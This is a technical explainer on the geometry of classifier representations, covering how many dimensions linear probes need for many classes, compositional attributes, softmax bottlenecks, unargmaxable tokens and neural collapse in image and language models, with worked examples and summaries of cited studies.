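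The square has four classes but only two dimensions because its classes are combinations of two attributes. The gap between K − 1 and the dimension of the means grows quickly with more attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classes, whose means could span up to 1,023 dimensions. But if each attribute shifts the representation along its own direction and the shifts add up, the class means are the corners of a ten-dimensional cube and span only ten dimensions.

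One probe can classify all 1,024 combinations from those ten dimensions. Each class is represented by a list of ten entries, +1 for yes and −1 for no, which serves as both the class mean and the class's row of weights. The correct class then scores 10. Every wrong attribute lowers the score by 2, so no other class scores above 8.

Hyperplanes in ten dimensions can separate almost none of the possible divisions of 1,024 classes into two groups. There are about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ such divisions, and by Cover's formula fewer than 10²⁴ of them are separable. These include the division by each of the ten yes-or-no attributes, but not the division by whether the number of "yes" answers is even.

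Ten dimensions are also the minimum if each attribute has its own linear probe. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove by counting regions that k concepts need at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has. With ten yes-or-no attributes, each probe cuts the space with one hyperplane, and each of the 1,024 combinations of answers needs its own region. In nine dimensions, ten hyperplanes create at most 1,023 regions, which is one too few.

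The count of ten depends on each attribute adding the same shift regardless of the others. If the shift for "formal" differed between French and English, the four means in the earlier example would no longer form a parallelogram and could span three dimensions. Uselis and colleagues tested this additivity on pretrained image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, using images whose attributes vary in all combinations. One of their datasets, dSprites, varies shape, orientation, size, colour, and horizontal and vertical position.

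They estimated a vector for each attribute value by averaging the representations of all images with that value, then measured how well sums of these vectors reproduced the individual representations. Before measuring, they kept only the subspace that linear probes for the attributes used and rescaled its dimensions to equal variance.

The sums explained between 40% and 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline, so these models are partly additive. The measurement covers only the probes' subspace, so the unexplained part can't just be information unrelated to the attributes. It could include interactions between attributes, which would add dimensions to the span of the class means, or variation that follows no simple rule.

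### Fixed scores for "on" and "off"

The number of dimensions needed also depends on the conditions the probe's scores must meet. Argmax only requires the correct value to score highest. Uselis and colleagues also analyse a stricter, idealised case, in which a probe gives one fixed score whenever its value is present and a lower fixed score whenever it is absent. A probe for "red" would then give the same score to a red square and a red circle, and the same lower score to a blue square and a green circle.

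Their result concerns k concepts with n values each, where k and n are at least 2. All nᵏ combinations occur. Each value j of each concept i has its own weight vector w_ij and no constant, and the score w_ij·h equals α if the value is present and β if it is not. If α differs from β and from −β(n − 1), the representation needs at least

d ≥ 1 + k(n − 1)

dimensions, and a construction with exactly that many exists.

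The proof computes the rank of a table of scores with kn rows, one per probe, and nᵏ columns, one per combination. The table is the product of the weight matrix and the representation matrix, so its rank cannot exceed d. In any column, exactly one of the n probes for a concept scores α and the others score β, so the rows for each concept sum to α + β(n − 1) in every column.

All k concepts have this same row of totals, so k − 1 of the rows are redundant. Uselis and colleagues show that no other dependence exists, so the rank is kn − (k − 1) = 1 + k(n − 1). Their example has two concepts with three values each, which gives six rows and nine columns. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, each block of three rows adds up to 1.4 in every column, and the table has rank 5.

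The extra 1 is needed because the probes cannot add constants to their scores. If they could, the constants could absorb the shared row of totals, and k(n − 1) dimensions would be enough. Each concept would then take n − 1 dimensions, the same maximum as for a single softmax probe with n classes. The condition on α and −β(n − 1) would also be unnecessary, since it only excludes the case in which the totals are already zero.

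The table compares this bound with the class-count ceiling and with the minimum for separate argmax probes, one per concept.

| Concepts and values | Combined classes K | K − 1 | Fixed on and off scores, no constants | Argmax for each concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 concepts, 3 values | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 concepts, 2 values | 1,024 | 1,023 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 concepts, 10 values | 10 billion | 9,999,999,999 | 91 | 10 |

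Trained models do not have to meet the on-and-off standard, and measurements suggest they often don't. In the pretrained image models, concepts with ordered or continuous values, such as size and position, took up at most four principal components, and often two or fewer, while concepts with discrete values took up more. In synthetic experiments by Uselis and colleagues, embeddings trained with softmax cross-entropy used close to the minimum of k dimensions. Those trained with binary cross-entropy, which treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question, typically needed about 2k.

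### A concept subspace of K − 1 dimensions by definition

Some work on language models assumes K − 1 dimensions. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) divide a model's representation space into a concept subspace and the subspace orthogonal to it, and define the concept subspace to have one dimension fewer than the concept has values. For a rating from one to five stars, the concept subspace would have four dimensions even if the five class means lay on a line.

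Guerner and colleagues' main example is the grammatical number of English verbs. It has three values, singular ("walks"), plural ("walk") and not applicable, so by the definition it needs two dimensions. In their experiments they left out "not applicable", because it is by far the most likely value in most contexts and erasing the concept there would be trivial. With two values left, LEACE, a method for linear erasure, produced a one-dimensional subspace. This result follows from the choice of labels and does not show that the models encode grammatical number along a single direction.

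To test how much that one dimension contains, Guerner and colleagues combined the concept component from one context with the remaining component from another, which breaks any correlation between the two. They used the model's next-word probabilities to measure how much information each component contained about whether the next verb was singular or plural.

| Model and concept | Share of the information in the one dimension | Share lost when the dimension is removed |
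|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, English verb number | 52% | 78% |
| Llama 2, English verb number | 55% | 76% |
| French GPT-2, grammatical gender | 34% | 57% |

The dimension contains much, but not all, of the information about verb number. Guerner and colleagues could not determine whether the shortfall comes from a nonlinear encoding or from LEACE picking up correlated features. Changing that one component was still enough to control whether GPT-2 and Llama 2 produced singular or plural verbs. The same intervention did not control grammatical gender in French.

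## Separating many classes in fewer dimensions

A linear probe can separate any number of classes in two dimensions, or in one if it adds a constant to each class's score. With so few dimensions, the classes sit close together, so a little noise causes mistakes. Adding dimensions lets the classes sit farther apart and lets the probe rank them in more ways.

### Circles and parabolas

Place the weights of K classes evenly around a circle of radius 1:

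w_k = (cos 2πk/K, sin 2πk/K), for k = 1, …, K.

Suppose every representation of class k lies exactly at w_k. The score of class j is then the cosine of the angle between w_j and w_k, which is 1 for the correct class and less than 1 for every other class. Argmax therefore picks the correct class, however large K is.

One dimension is too few for this without constants. The class with the largest weight wins whenever the representation x is positive, the class with the smallest weight wins whenever x is negative, and no other class ever wins. Constants remove this limit. Give class k the score

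kx − k²/2.

This equals x²/2 − (x − k)²/2. The first term is the same for every class, so the class whose number is closest to x gets the highest score. At x = 3.2, for example, classes 2, 3 and 4 score 4.4, 5.1 and 4.8. A one-dimensional probe with constants is the same as a two-dimensional probe without constants applied to the point (x, 1). The two-dimensional probe's weight vectors are the pairs (k, −k²/2), which lie on a parabola.

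### How much room each class gets

The one-vs-rest distance measures how well separated a class is from the others. It is the distance from the class's point to the convex hull of the other classes' points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If the weight vectors and the representation all have length one, it is also the largest margin by which the class's score can exceed every other class's score at once.

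On the circle, the nearest part of the hull is the chord between a point's two neighbours, at a distance of 1 − cos(2π/K).

Placing one class at each corner of an m-dimensional cube gives K = 2^m classes. Each corner is a vector whose entries are all either 1/√m or −1/√m, so it has length 1. The closest point to a corner in the convex hull of the other corners is the average of its m neighbours, which each differ from it in one entry. This average is 1 − 2/m times the corner, so the distance between them is 2/m.

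A regular simplex with K corners uses all K − 1 dimensions. If it is centered at the origin and each corner is at distance 1 from the center, the corners sum to zero, so the average of all corners except one is −1/(K − 1) times the remaining corner. The distance between that corner and the average of the others is therefore K/(K − 1).

The table compares these arrangements for 16 classes, along with a fourth that puts two opposite points on each of eight axes. The last column gives the error rate when each representation is its class's point plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every dimension.

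| Arrangement of 16 classes | Dimensions | One-vs-rest distance | Errors with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 0.076 | 33% |
| Cube | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Opposite pairs on eight axes | 8 | 1 | 0.25% |
| Regular simplex | 15 | 1.07 | 0.17% |

The boundary between two classes is halfway between their points. Neighbours on the circle are 0.39 apart, so the boundary is 0.195 from each point, about one standard deviation of the noise. Neighbours on the cube are 1 apart, so the boundary is 2.5 standard deviations away. Each added dimension adds noise, but the points move far enough apart to outweigh it. Most of the gain comes from the first few added dimensions, and going from 8 to 15 changes little.

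On the circle, the distance shrinks quickly as K grows, roughly as 2π²/K². For the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes in the previous section, the distance is about 0.00002 on a circle, 0.2 on a ten-dimensional cube and 1.001 on a simplex with 1,023 dimensions. A network could compensate with larger activations, but the circle would need a radius about 100 times that of the cube to put neighbours as far apart as they are on the cube.

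### The best arrangement for a given number of dimensions

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, define a softmax code as an arrangement of K points on the unit sphere in d dimensions that makes the smallest one-vs-rest distance as large as possible. They prove that evenly spaced points on the circle form a softmax code in two dimensions, and that the vertices of a regular simplex form one when K is at most d + 1. For K between d + 2 and 2d, the largest possible value of this smallest distance is 1.

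By this measure, the separation of 16 classes therefore stays the same from 8 to 14 dimensions and rises by a final 7% at 15. In some dimensions, another arrangement fits more classes than the cube at the same distance. In four dimensions, for example, the cube fits 16 classes at a distance of 0.5, while the vectors with two entries of ±1/√2 and two zeros fit 24.

Most other cases have no simple formula, but Jiang and colleagues bound the best distance ρ from both sides. For K that is not very small compared with d,

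½ [ (√π/K) · Γ((d+1)/2) / Γ(d/2+1) ]^(2/(d−1)) ≤ ρ ≤ 2 [ (2√π/K) · Γ((d+1)/2) / Γ(d/2) ]^(1/(d−1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For 100 classes in 10 dimensions this gives a range from 0.17 to 1.50. The upper end is loose, since ρ cannot exceed 1 once K is above d + 1. The lower bound is more useful. It guarantees a distance of about 0.47 for a million classes in 512 dimensions.

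The number of dimensions needed for a fixed distance grows only with the logarithm of K. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit from the other side. If all vectors have length one and each of K classes must be able to lead the rest by 2γ, then

d ≥ log K / log(1 + 1/γ).

Each class needs a representation on which it scores highest by that lead, and these representations must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around them don't overlap, and only a limited number fit into d dimensions. By this count, separating a million classes with a lead of 0.2 takes at least six dimensions, though the true minimum may be higher.

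### Do trained networks find it?

In neural collapse, trained classifiers tend to shrink each class to a point and spread these points evenly. Even spacing is possible only if the number of classes K is at most d + 1, where d is the number of dimensions. Jiang and colleagues propose a generalised version for more classes, in which the classifier weights approach a softmax code and align with the class means.

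To test it, they trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on photographs of 100 kinds of object and narrowed its last layer to 10 dimensions. They fixed all representations and weights at length one, and divided the scores by a constant called the temperature before applying softmax. At low temperatures, the classes shrank towards points, the weights lined up with the class means, and the smallest one-vs-rest distance approached the best value that a separate numerical search found. Test accuracy was also higher at low temperatures. The same measures moved towards their predicted values for 10,000 faces in 512 dimensions.

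Jiang and colleagues also trained a network on 30 classes in two dimensions, replacing the length constraint with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The class means had unequal lengths and were unevenly spaced. A softmax code is therefore a poor guess for how class means are arranged in networks trained without a length constraint.

When classes are too crowded to form a regular simplex, where every pair is equally far apart, which classes become neighbours can affect accuracy. Jiang and colleagues trained a network with two-dimensional features on cars, trucks, cats and dogs, for which the best arrangement is four points spaced 90 degrees apart. Cats and dogs ended up adjacent in all five runs. When they fixed the weights so that cats and dogs were opposite, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the two arrangements in which cats and dogs were adjacent.

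### Rankings that cannot occur

With fewer than K − 1 dimensions, a probe cannot rank K classes in every possible order. Four classes form six pairs, and each pair has a boundary where its two scores are equal. In two dimensions, if the scores have no constant terms, these boundaries are six lines through the origin that divide the plane into 12 sectors. The ranking is the same throughout a sector, so only 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. Adding constant terms lets the lines move away from the origin, which increases the number of regions, and therefore rankings, to 18.

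Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, give these counts for up to ten classes. The count depends only on K, d and whether the probe has constants, apart from special cases such as weights that lie on a line. The weights decide which rankings are possible. For ten classes there are 3,628,800 rankings in total:

| Dimensions | Possible rankings without constants | With constants |
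|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 46 |
| 2 | 90 | 916 |
| 3 | 1,742 | 10,366 |
| 5 | 128,288 | 342,964 |
| 8 | 2,903,040 | 3,265,920 |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 3,628,800 |

Reducing the number of dimensions eliminates a larger share of the rankings than of the two-group splits counted in the previous section. With ten classes, five dimensions preserve 381 of the 511 splits but fewer than 10% of the rankings, even with constants.

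This loss does not affect a probe that reports only its top class, but it matters to a researcher who interprets the second- and third-ranked classes. On the circle, for example, the second-ranked class is one of the top class's two neighbours for every input.

A language model's output layer is a linear classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary, and it can produce only a tiny fraction of all conceivable token rankings. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) took 100 complete rankings of the 50,304 tokens of Pythia 70M, a small model with 512 dimensions, and checked whether other output layers could produce them. None could, including the same model's layer after a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001.

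### Classes that can never win

A more serious failure occurs when a class cannot score highest for any representation. For example, three classes could have the weight rows (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1), which are the topic rows from the first section without their zeros, and a fourth class could have the row (0, 0). Without constants, the fourth class always scores 0. The other three scores sum to zero, so at least one of them is 0 or higher, and the fourth class never scores higher than all the others.

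A class also can't score higher than all the others if its weights lie inside the convex hull of theirs. Its weights are then a weighted average of theirs, so its score is the same average of their scores, and an average can't exceed the largest value. When the weights lie on a circle, every class can score highest because each point is a corner of the hull.

Such a class can still win if its constant is large enough. In the example, a constant of 1 makes the fourth class win near the origin. In general, for every way of writing the class's weights as a weighted average of the other classes' weights, its constant must exceed the same weighted average of their constants. The parabola meets this condition because −k²/2 is always higher than the average of the constants on either side of it.

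Grivas and colleagues searched 150 public models for tokens that could never receive the highest score. For each token, they used linear programming to look for a representation that gives it a higher score than every other token. They limited each activation to between −100 and 100, because networks do not produce arbitrarily large ones.

They found such tokens in 13 models, all 512-dimensional translation systems from one collection. The seven language models they tested, including BERT and GPT-2, had none. The 13 affected models had constants, so constants do not guarantee that every class can be predicted. The affected tokens were almost all rare fragments or noise, and only two were word stems, so the effect on translations was probably small.

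The problem is rare in high dimensions, because almost every point in a random set is then a corner of the hull. With random weights for 10,000 classes, Grivas and colleagues expect no such tokens above about 30 dimensions. The risk is greater for a probe restricted to a few dimensions. The same linear programme can check each of the probe's classes.

### The softmax bottleneck

Having few dimensions also limits the probabilities that a softmax classifier can produce. A language model's log-probabilities form a table with one row per context and one column per token. The model computes them from a table of scores that has rank at most d, like the table of probe scores in the previous section. Softmax then subtracts one number from all the scores in each row, which can raise the rank to d + 1. If the table of true log-probabilities has rank greater than d + 1, the model must get the distribution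 wrong in at least one context.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) named this limit and proposed that natural language exceeds it. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) tested that idea by comparing a transformer's predictions with how often each token followed a given context in the training text. A freely fitted table of scores with the same rank limit as the model approximated these frequencies well, and more closely than the transformer did. The rank limit therefore does not account for most of the model's errors on that sample. The study leaves open whether a larger sample would have a higher rank.

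The limit hardly applies to the most likely tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) uses the circle to prove that two dimensions are enough to give the top token its correct probability for any vocabulary size V. The representation's direction determines which token is most likely, and its length determines that token's probability, which rises from 1/V at length zero towards 1 as the length increases. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens.

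### Several classes at once

Two dimensions are enough for any single class to score highest, but when the classes lie on a circle, only neighbouring classes can tie for the highest score. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) explains that, with more than d + 1 classes in d dimensions, every set of m classes can tie for the highest score only if m is at most d/2, rounded down. Placing the classes on the curve (t, t², …, t^d), which extends the parabola, reaches this limit.

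Any two classes can therefore tie for first in four dimensions, however many classes there are. One way to do it is to give the class at angle t on the circle the weights

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t).

For the classes at angles a and b to tie, the score at each angle t can be

−(1 − cos(t − a))(1 − cos(t − b)),

which is zero at a and b and negative everywhere else. Multiplying this out gives a weighted sum of the four weights, plus a constant that is the same for every class and so has no effect.

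A stricter task is to give any chosen set of k items positive scores and all other items negative ones. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) shows that this takes 2k + 1 dimensions if no constants are added to the scores, however many items there are. Each item gets a different number t and the vector (1, t, t², …, t^(2k)), so its score is a polynomial of degree 2k in t. Such a polynomial can change sign 2k times, which is enough to make it positive at the k chosen items and negative at all the others.

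These constructions again leave tiny gaps between scores. Weller and colleagues looked for workable arrangements by optimising the document and query vectors directly, without any text or network. Every pair of documents had to be the top two results for some query. For 100 documents this took more than 18 dimensions, although four are enough in principle. The optimisation might have missed solutions with fewer dimensions, but real search systems face the same difficulty and also have to learn from text.

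Probes need even more dimensions if they have to read several features at the same time. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) consider m possible features, at most k of which are present in any input. Each feature has its own linear probe, which must recover the feature's value within a fixed error.

Linear probes can read m features, with at most k present at once, in about k² log m dimensions, and the minimum is nearly as high. A nonlinear decoder can work with about k log(m/k). Linear probes need more because each feature that is present can shift the readings of the other probes. In the worst case, k such shifts add up, so each must be smaller than the allowed error divided by k. When only one feature is present at a time, the number of dimensions needed again grows only logarithmically with m.

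### Fewer dimensions can slow training

A low-dimensional arrangement may exist but still be hard to learn. Godey and Artzi trained eight language models that differed only in the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. Each had about 2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and was trained on about 11 billion tokens of text.

| Output rank | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
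| 32 | 42.0% |
| 256 | 49.1% |
| 1,024 | 50.4% |
| 4,096 | 50.8% |

The model with rank 4,096 reached the final training quality of the model with rank 32 after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the total. Godey and Artzi attribute the gap to a loss in the training correction, which has one entry per token in the vocabulary but has to pass back through the few dimensions of the output layer. In several families of trained models, the correction lost 95% to 99% of its size there. The comparison of ranks does not establish that cause, because a lower rank also limits which probabilities the model can express.

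A second experiment largely removes that limit. It uses an artificial language in which each text is one randomly chosen symbol repeated throughout. The circle construction can predict such texts almost perfectly in two dimensions, but a model with 576 dimensions did worse as the vocabulary grew. At the largest vocabulary sizes, none of the learning rates that Godey and Artzi tried worked properly. Part of the failure may have come from having fewer examples of each symbol, because the total amount of text stayed the same: each symbol appeared about 300 times with a vocabulary of 131,072, compared with 40,000 times with a vocabulary of 1,024.

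*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) proposes a second route from the network to its predictions, which eases both the limit on probabilities and the loss of training signal.

An ordinary linear probe avoids the training problem because fitting it is convex. But the probed network learned its representations through its own output layer, so the number of dimensions at that layer can still affect how the classes are arranged.

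## How training arranges the classes

Image classifiers that train for long enough tend to place their class means at the corners of a regular simplex, which takes K − 1 dimensions for K classes, or a line for two. With more classes, weight decay across several layers favours arrangements with fewer dimensions, although training often ends at the simplex anyway. In language models, by contrast, most of the variation remains within classes.

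### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image-recognition network on seven datasets with equally large classes. They continued long after the networks had classified almost every training image correctly. In the last layer before the output, four changes happened together:

1. The representations of each class shrank towards their class mean.
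2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another.
3. Each class's row of weights in the output layer lined up with its class mean.
4. The network's prediction came to match the class with the nearest mean.

Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse. The second property describes a regular simplex, in which the cosine between any two class means is −1/(K − 1). To derive this value, let a be the length of every centred mean and c the average cosine between pairs. The centred means sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too:

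Ka² + K(K − 1)a²c = 0.

Solving for c gives −1/(K − 1). Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that any centred vectors of equal length have this average cosine, so the average is not evidence of a simplex. In the earlier example of four text classes arranged in a square, the cosines between one corner and the other three are 0, 0 and −1, while in a tetrahedron all three are −1/3. Both sets average −1/3, so only the variation between pairs distinguishes the two shapes. Papyan and colleagues also measured this variation and found that it shrank during training.

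With two classes, the cosine is −1, so the class means lie on opposite sides of the overall mean, on a line through it. This is true of any two equally large classes, even in an untrained network, because the overall mean is halfway between them. So with two classes, only the other three properties depend on training.

The third property is relevant to choosing a probe's direction because it makes w_j − w_l parallel to m_j − m_l after collapse. The network itself therefore separates each pair of classes along the difference between their means.

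These measurements come from training images, but researchers usually score probes on held-out examples. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran report that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, did not show neural collapse on the test images.

### A model with free features

Most proofs about collapse use the unconstrained features model. It treats the last-layer representation h_i of each training example as a free variable, as if the earlier layers could put it anywhere. It then minimises

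average loss + (λ/2)(Σ_k ‖w_k‖² + Σ_i ‖h_i‖²)

over the representations and the output weights together. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives the correct class. The second term is weight decay with strength λ.

If the weights stay fixed, each representation can be optimized separately to lower the loss for its label while limiting its length. This optimization problem is strictly convex, so it has exactly one solution. The problem is the same for all examples with the same label, so their representations end up at the same point, which is the first property of collapse.

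The remaining problem is to arrange K points and K rows of weights, and a regular simplex separates the classes as widely as possible for vectors of a given length. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, summarise earlier proofs that neural collapse is the best solution of this model. The only other stationary points are saddles, which gradient descent can escape.

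The model contains no inputs, so it predicts the same simplex whether the labels describe the images or are random. It also applies weight decay to only one layer of weights, and adding more layers changes the result.

### Two classes and many classes in deeper models

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli studied a deep version of the model in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias* (2024). The free features pass through several layers of weights, and between layers a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Weight decay applies to the features and every layer. Deep neural collapse means that all these layers collapse. The model has no constants and uses squared error, so its collapsed class means are perpendicular to one another and span K dimensions instead of K − 1.

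For two classes, deep collapse is the best solution at any depth. The same three researchers had proved this in *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (2023). With more classes, the answer depends on the number of layers:

| Layers of weights | Proof that collapse is not optimal | Experiments beat collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None (collapse is optimal) | None |
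| 3 | 10 or more classes | 7 or more classes |
| 4 or more | 6 or more classes | 3 or more classes |

Two classes are a special case because collapse already gives their means the lowest possible rank, which is two. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so if the two class means spanned only one dimension, they would lie on the same ray from the origin. Later layers without bias terms would keep them on a common ray, and the outputs could not match two different labels.

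Two dimensions can also be enough for more than two classes, because the K class means can point in different directions within a plane and a final ReLU can then separate them. Neural collapse uses K dimensions, so the planar arrangement uses fewer dimensions when there are three or more classes.

### Why weight decay favours low rank

Suppose that a product of p matrices has to stretch its input by a factor s along some direction. The cheapest way is to divide the work equally. Each matrix then stretches by s^(1/p), which adds s^(2/p) to its sum of squared weights. For stretches s₁, s₂, … along perpendicular directions, the total penalty is

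(λp/2)(s₁^(2/p) + s₂^(2/p) + …).

As p grows, s^(2/p) approaches 1 for every positive s, so the sum in brackets approaches the number of directions, which is the rank. The table gives this sum for one direction with a stretch of 9 and for nine directions with a stretch of 1.

| Matrices in the product | One direction, stretch 9 | Nine directions, stretch 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
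| 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 9 |

Spreading the same total stretch over many directions lowers the weight penalty when there is a single matrix, but raises it when there are more than two. This calculation ignores the ReLUs, but a ReLU has no effect on a layer whose values are all positive or zero.

### A better solution than collapse

Súkeník and colleagues prove that collapse is not optimal by constructing a solution with a lower loss. For ten classes, the construction uses five points and the ten lines between them. Each point represents a direction in the intermediate layers, and each line represents a class that is active in the directions of its two endpoints. Up to scale, the class for points 1 and 2 has the mean (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the class for points 1 and 3 has (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). The ten means span five dimensions, half as many as under collapse, and the ReLUs leave them unchanged.

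The last hidden layer has to make the ten classes independent again. In the simplest version it has one unit per class, with a weight of −1 on the class's own two points and +1 on the other three. The unit for class 12 responds as follows:

| Input class | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −2 | 0 |
| The six classes that share one point with 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 34, 35 and 45, which share none | 2 | 2 |

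The ReLU raises the rank of the ten units' values from 5 to 10, so the output layer can give each class its own score. For class 12, it can add a third of each of units 12, 34, 35 and 45 and subtract a sixth of each of the other six. This score is 2 for inputs of class 12 and 0 for all others.

There are r(r − 1)/2 lines between r points, so K classes need a rank of about √(2K), or 10 for 45 classes and 100 for 4,950. The advantage over collapse also grows with the number of classes. With seven layers, the ratio of the collapsed solution's loss to this solution's loss grows at least as fast as the fourth root of K.

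Súkeník and colleagues prove that the best solution still shrinks each class to a point in the last hidden layer, which is the first property of collapse, but the points are arranged differently.

Gradient descent found similar solutions. The experiments below all used ten classes, so collapse would have given a rank of 10. The image experiments used a ResNet20 with several plain layers added at the end.

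| Experiment | Rank of intermediate layers |
|---|---|
| Free features, four layers | 5 to 8 |
| CIFAR-10, four added layers, weight decay from the ResNet's output onwards | 5 to 6 |
| CIFAR-10, five added layers, ordinary weight decay | 8 to 9 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), five added layers, ordinary weight decay | 5 to 7 |

Some runs, including one on the digits, reproduced the pattern of points and lines, but the two experiments with ordinary weight decay used strong settings. On CIFAR-10, the weight decay was 0.08, which is 160 times what Papyan and colleagues used on the same dataset. In the model with free features, weaker decay raised the rank. Wider layers made collapse more likely, even though collapse had a higher loss.

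### Why collapse persists

Garrod and Keating asked why collapse is so common if better solutions exist. They studied linear layers trained with cross-entropy loss, where collapse gives the usual simplex of rank K − 1. In this setting, collapse is not optimal for four or more classes with at least three layers, or for six or more classes with two layers. They construct a better solution that puts the classes in opposite pairs, with each pair on its own axis, and so uses K/2 dimensions.

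The threshold of four classes fits the dimension counts in earlier sections. Without constants, argmax needs two dimensions for three or more classes. The simplex for three classes has two dimensions, so four is the smallest number of classes whose simplex has more dimensions than argmax needs.

They argue that collapse persists partly because, when the weight decay λ is small, the loss has no downward curvature at a collapsed solution, so gradient descent can settle there. Moving to another arrangement would also lower the loss very little, because the loss of every arrangement that separates the classes approaches zero as λ does.

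The width of the layers also affects which solution training reaches. Many settings of the weights produce the same outputs, and Garrod and Keating count the dimensions of the set of such settings for each solution. As the layers get wider, the ratio of the count for collapse to the count for a solution of rank r approaches (K − 1)/r, which is 1.8 for ten classes in opposite pairs. In their simulations, collapse was unlikely in narrow layers and more common in wider ones. The count is only a heuristic, since low-rank solutions also appeared where the ratio was above 1.

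*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) found that depth favours low rank even without weight decay. Suppose each of five matrices has squared entries summing to 1, and r directions share this total equally. Their product then has size 1/r². For ten classes, this is 1/81 for the simplex, where r = 9, and 1/4 for a circle, where r = 2. The circle's larger scores make the network more confident, which lowers the training loss even though the classes are less separated relative to the size of the scores.

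Random initial weights counteract this tendency. Garrod and colleagues prove that in very wide networks the scores first move towards the simplex, which favours collapse early in training. They also trained ResNet-20 networks with added ReLU layers on digits and photographs. The rank fell with more layers and generally rose with width. On the digits, lower-rank networks usually did worse on test data, so a lower training loss did not mean a better classifier.

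Skip connections change the result again, because they add a layer's input to its output. A layer with zero weights then passes its input on unchanged and adds nothing to the penalty on squared weights. Even a large change adds little to the penalty when it is spread over many layers. Multiplying a number by e^a over L layers takes a weight of only about a/L in each layer, so the squared weights sum to about a²/L, which approaches zero as L grows. A high rank therefore no longer adds an extra penalty at every layer.

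*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the best solutions for regularized ResNets and transformers approach collapse as the networks get deeper. If each block contains two weight matrices, as in standard transformers, the proof requires weight decay that weakens with depth. In experiments on images and film reviews, with networks of up to 34 blocks, deeper networks collapsed more completely. The low-rank result therefore applies mainly to networks without skip connections, whereas most modern networks have them.

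### Finer classes inside a collapsed class

If collapse were complete, a representation would contain only the training label. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) by merging CIFAR-10's ten classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until the last layer appeared to collapse into a five-cornered simplex.

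Within each of the five clusters, the two original classes still formed separate groups, which Yang and colleagues recovered without using the original labels. They compressed each cluster to two dimensions, split it into two groups with a clustering algorithm, and trained a linear probe on the resulting ten groups. After they matched the groups to the original classes in the way that gave the highest score, the probe classified over 93% of the test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the merged classes had had identical representations, no probe could have scored above 50%.

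The means of the five merged classes span four dimensions, but a ten-class probe can use up to nine. The extra directions contain very little variance, but a linear probe can still use them by multiplying small differences by large weights. Small variance within classes therefore does not show that the network has discarded finer distinctions.

The result did not appear in VGG, an older network design without skip connections, and its strength depended on the learning rate and weight decay. The network also mixed classes that look alike. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 natural groups of the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles stayed together but were separate from buses and trains. When the same classes were grouped at random, the classes within each group separated much more clearly.

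Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with each class split at random into two labels. The representations first formed ten clusters and only later moved towards twenty. Traces of the ten original classes remained at the end of training.

### Language models

A language model's vocabulary usually has far more than d + 1 tokens, so the means of its token classes cannot form a regular simplex. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists further obstacles: some tokens are much more common than others, the same context can continue in different ways, and training stops long before the model predicts every token correctly.

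"Linguistic Collapse: Neural Collapse in (Large) Language Models" studies 230 small models trained on simple stories, with a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens and representations of 64 to 1,024 dimensions. With more scale and training, the class means spread more evenly over a sphere, as in the many-class arrangements in the previous section. The output weights did not line up consistently with the class means. Among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, the evenness of the spread accounted for 49% of the variation in validation loss.

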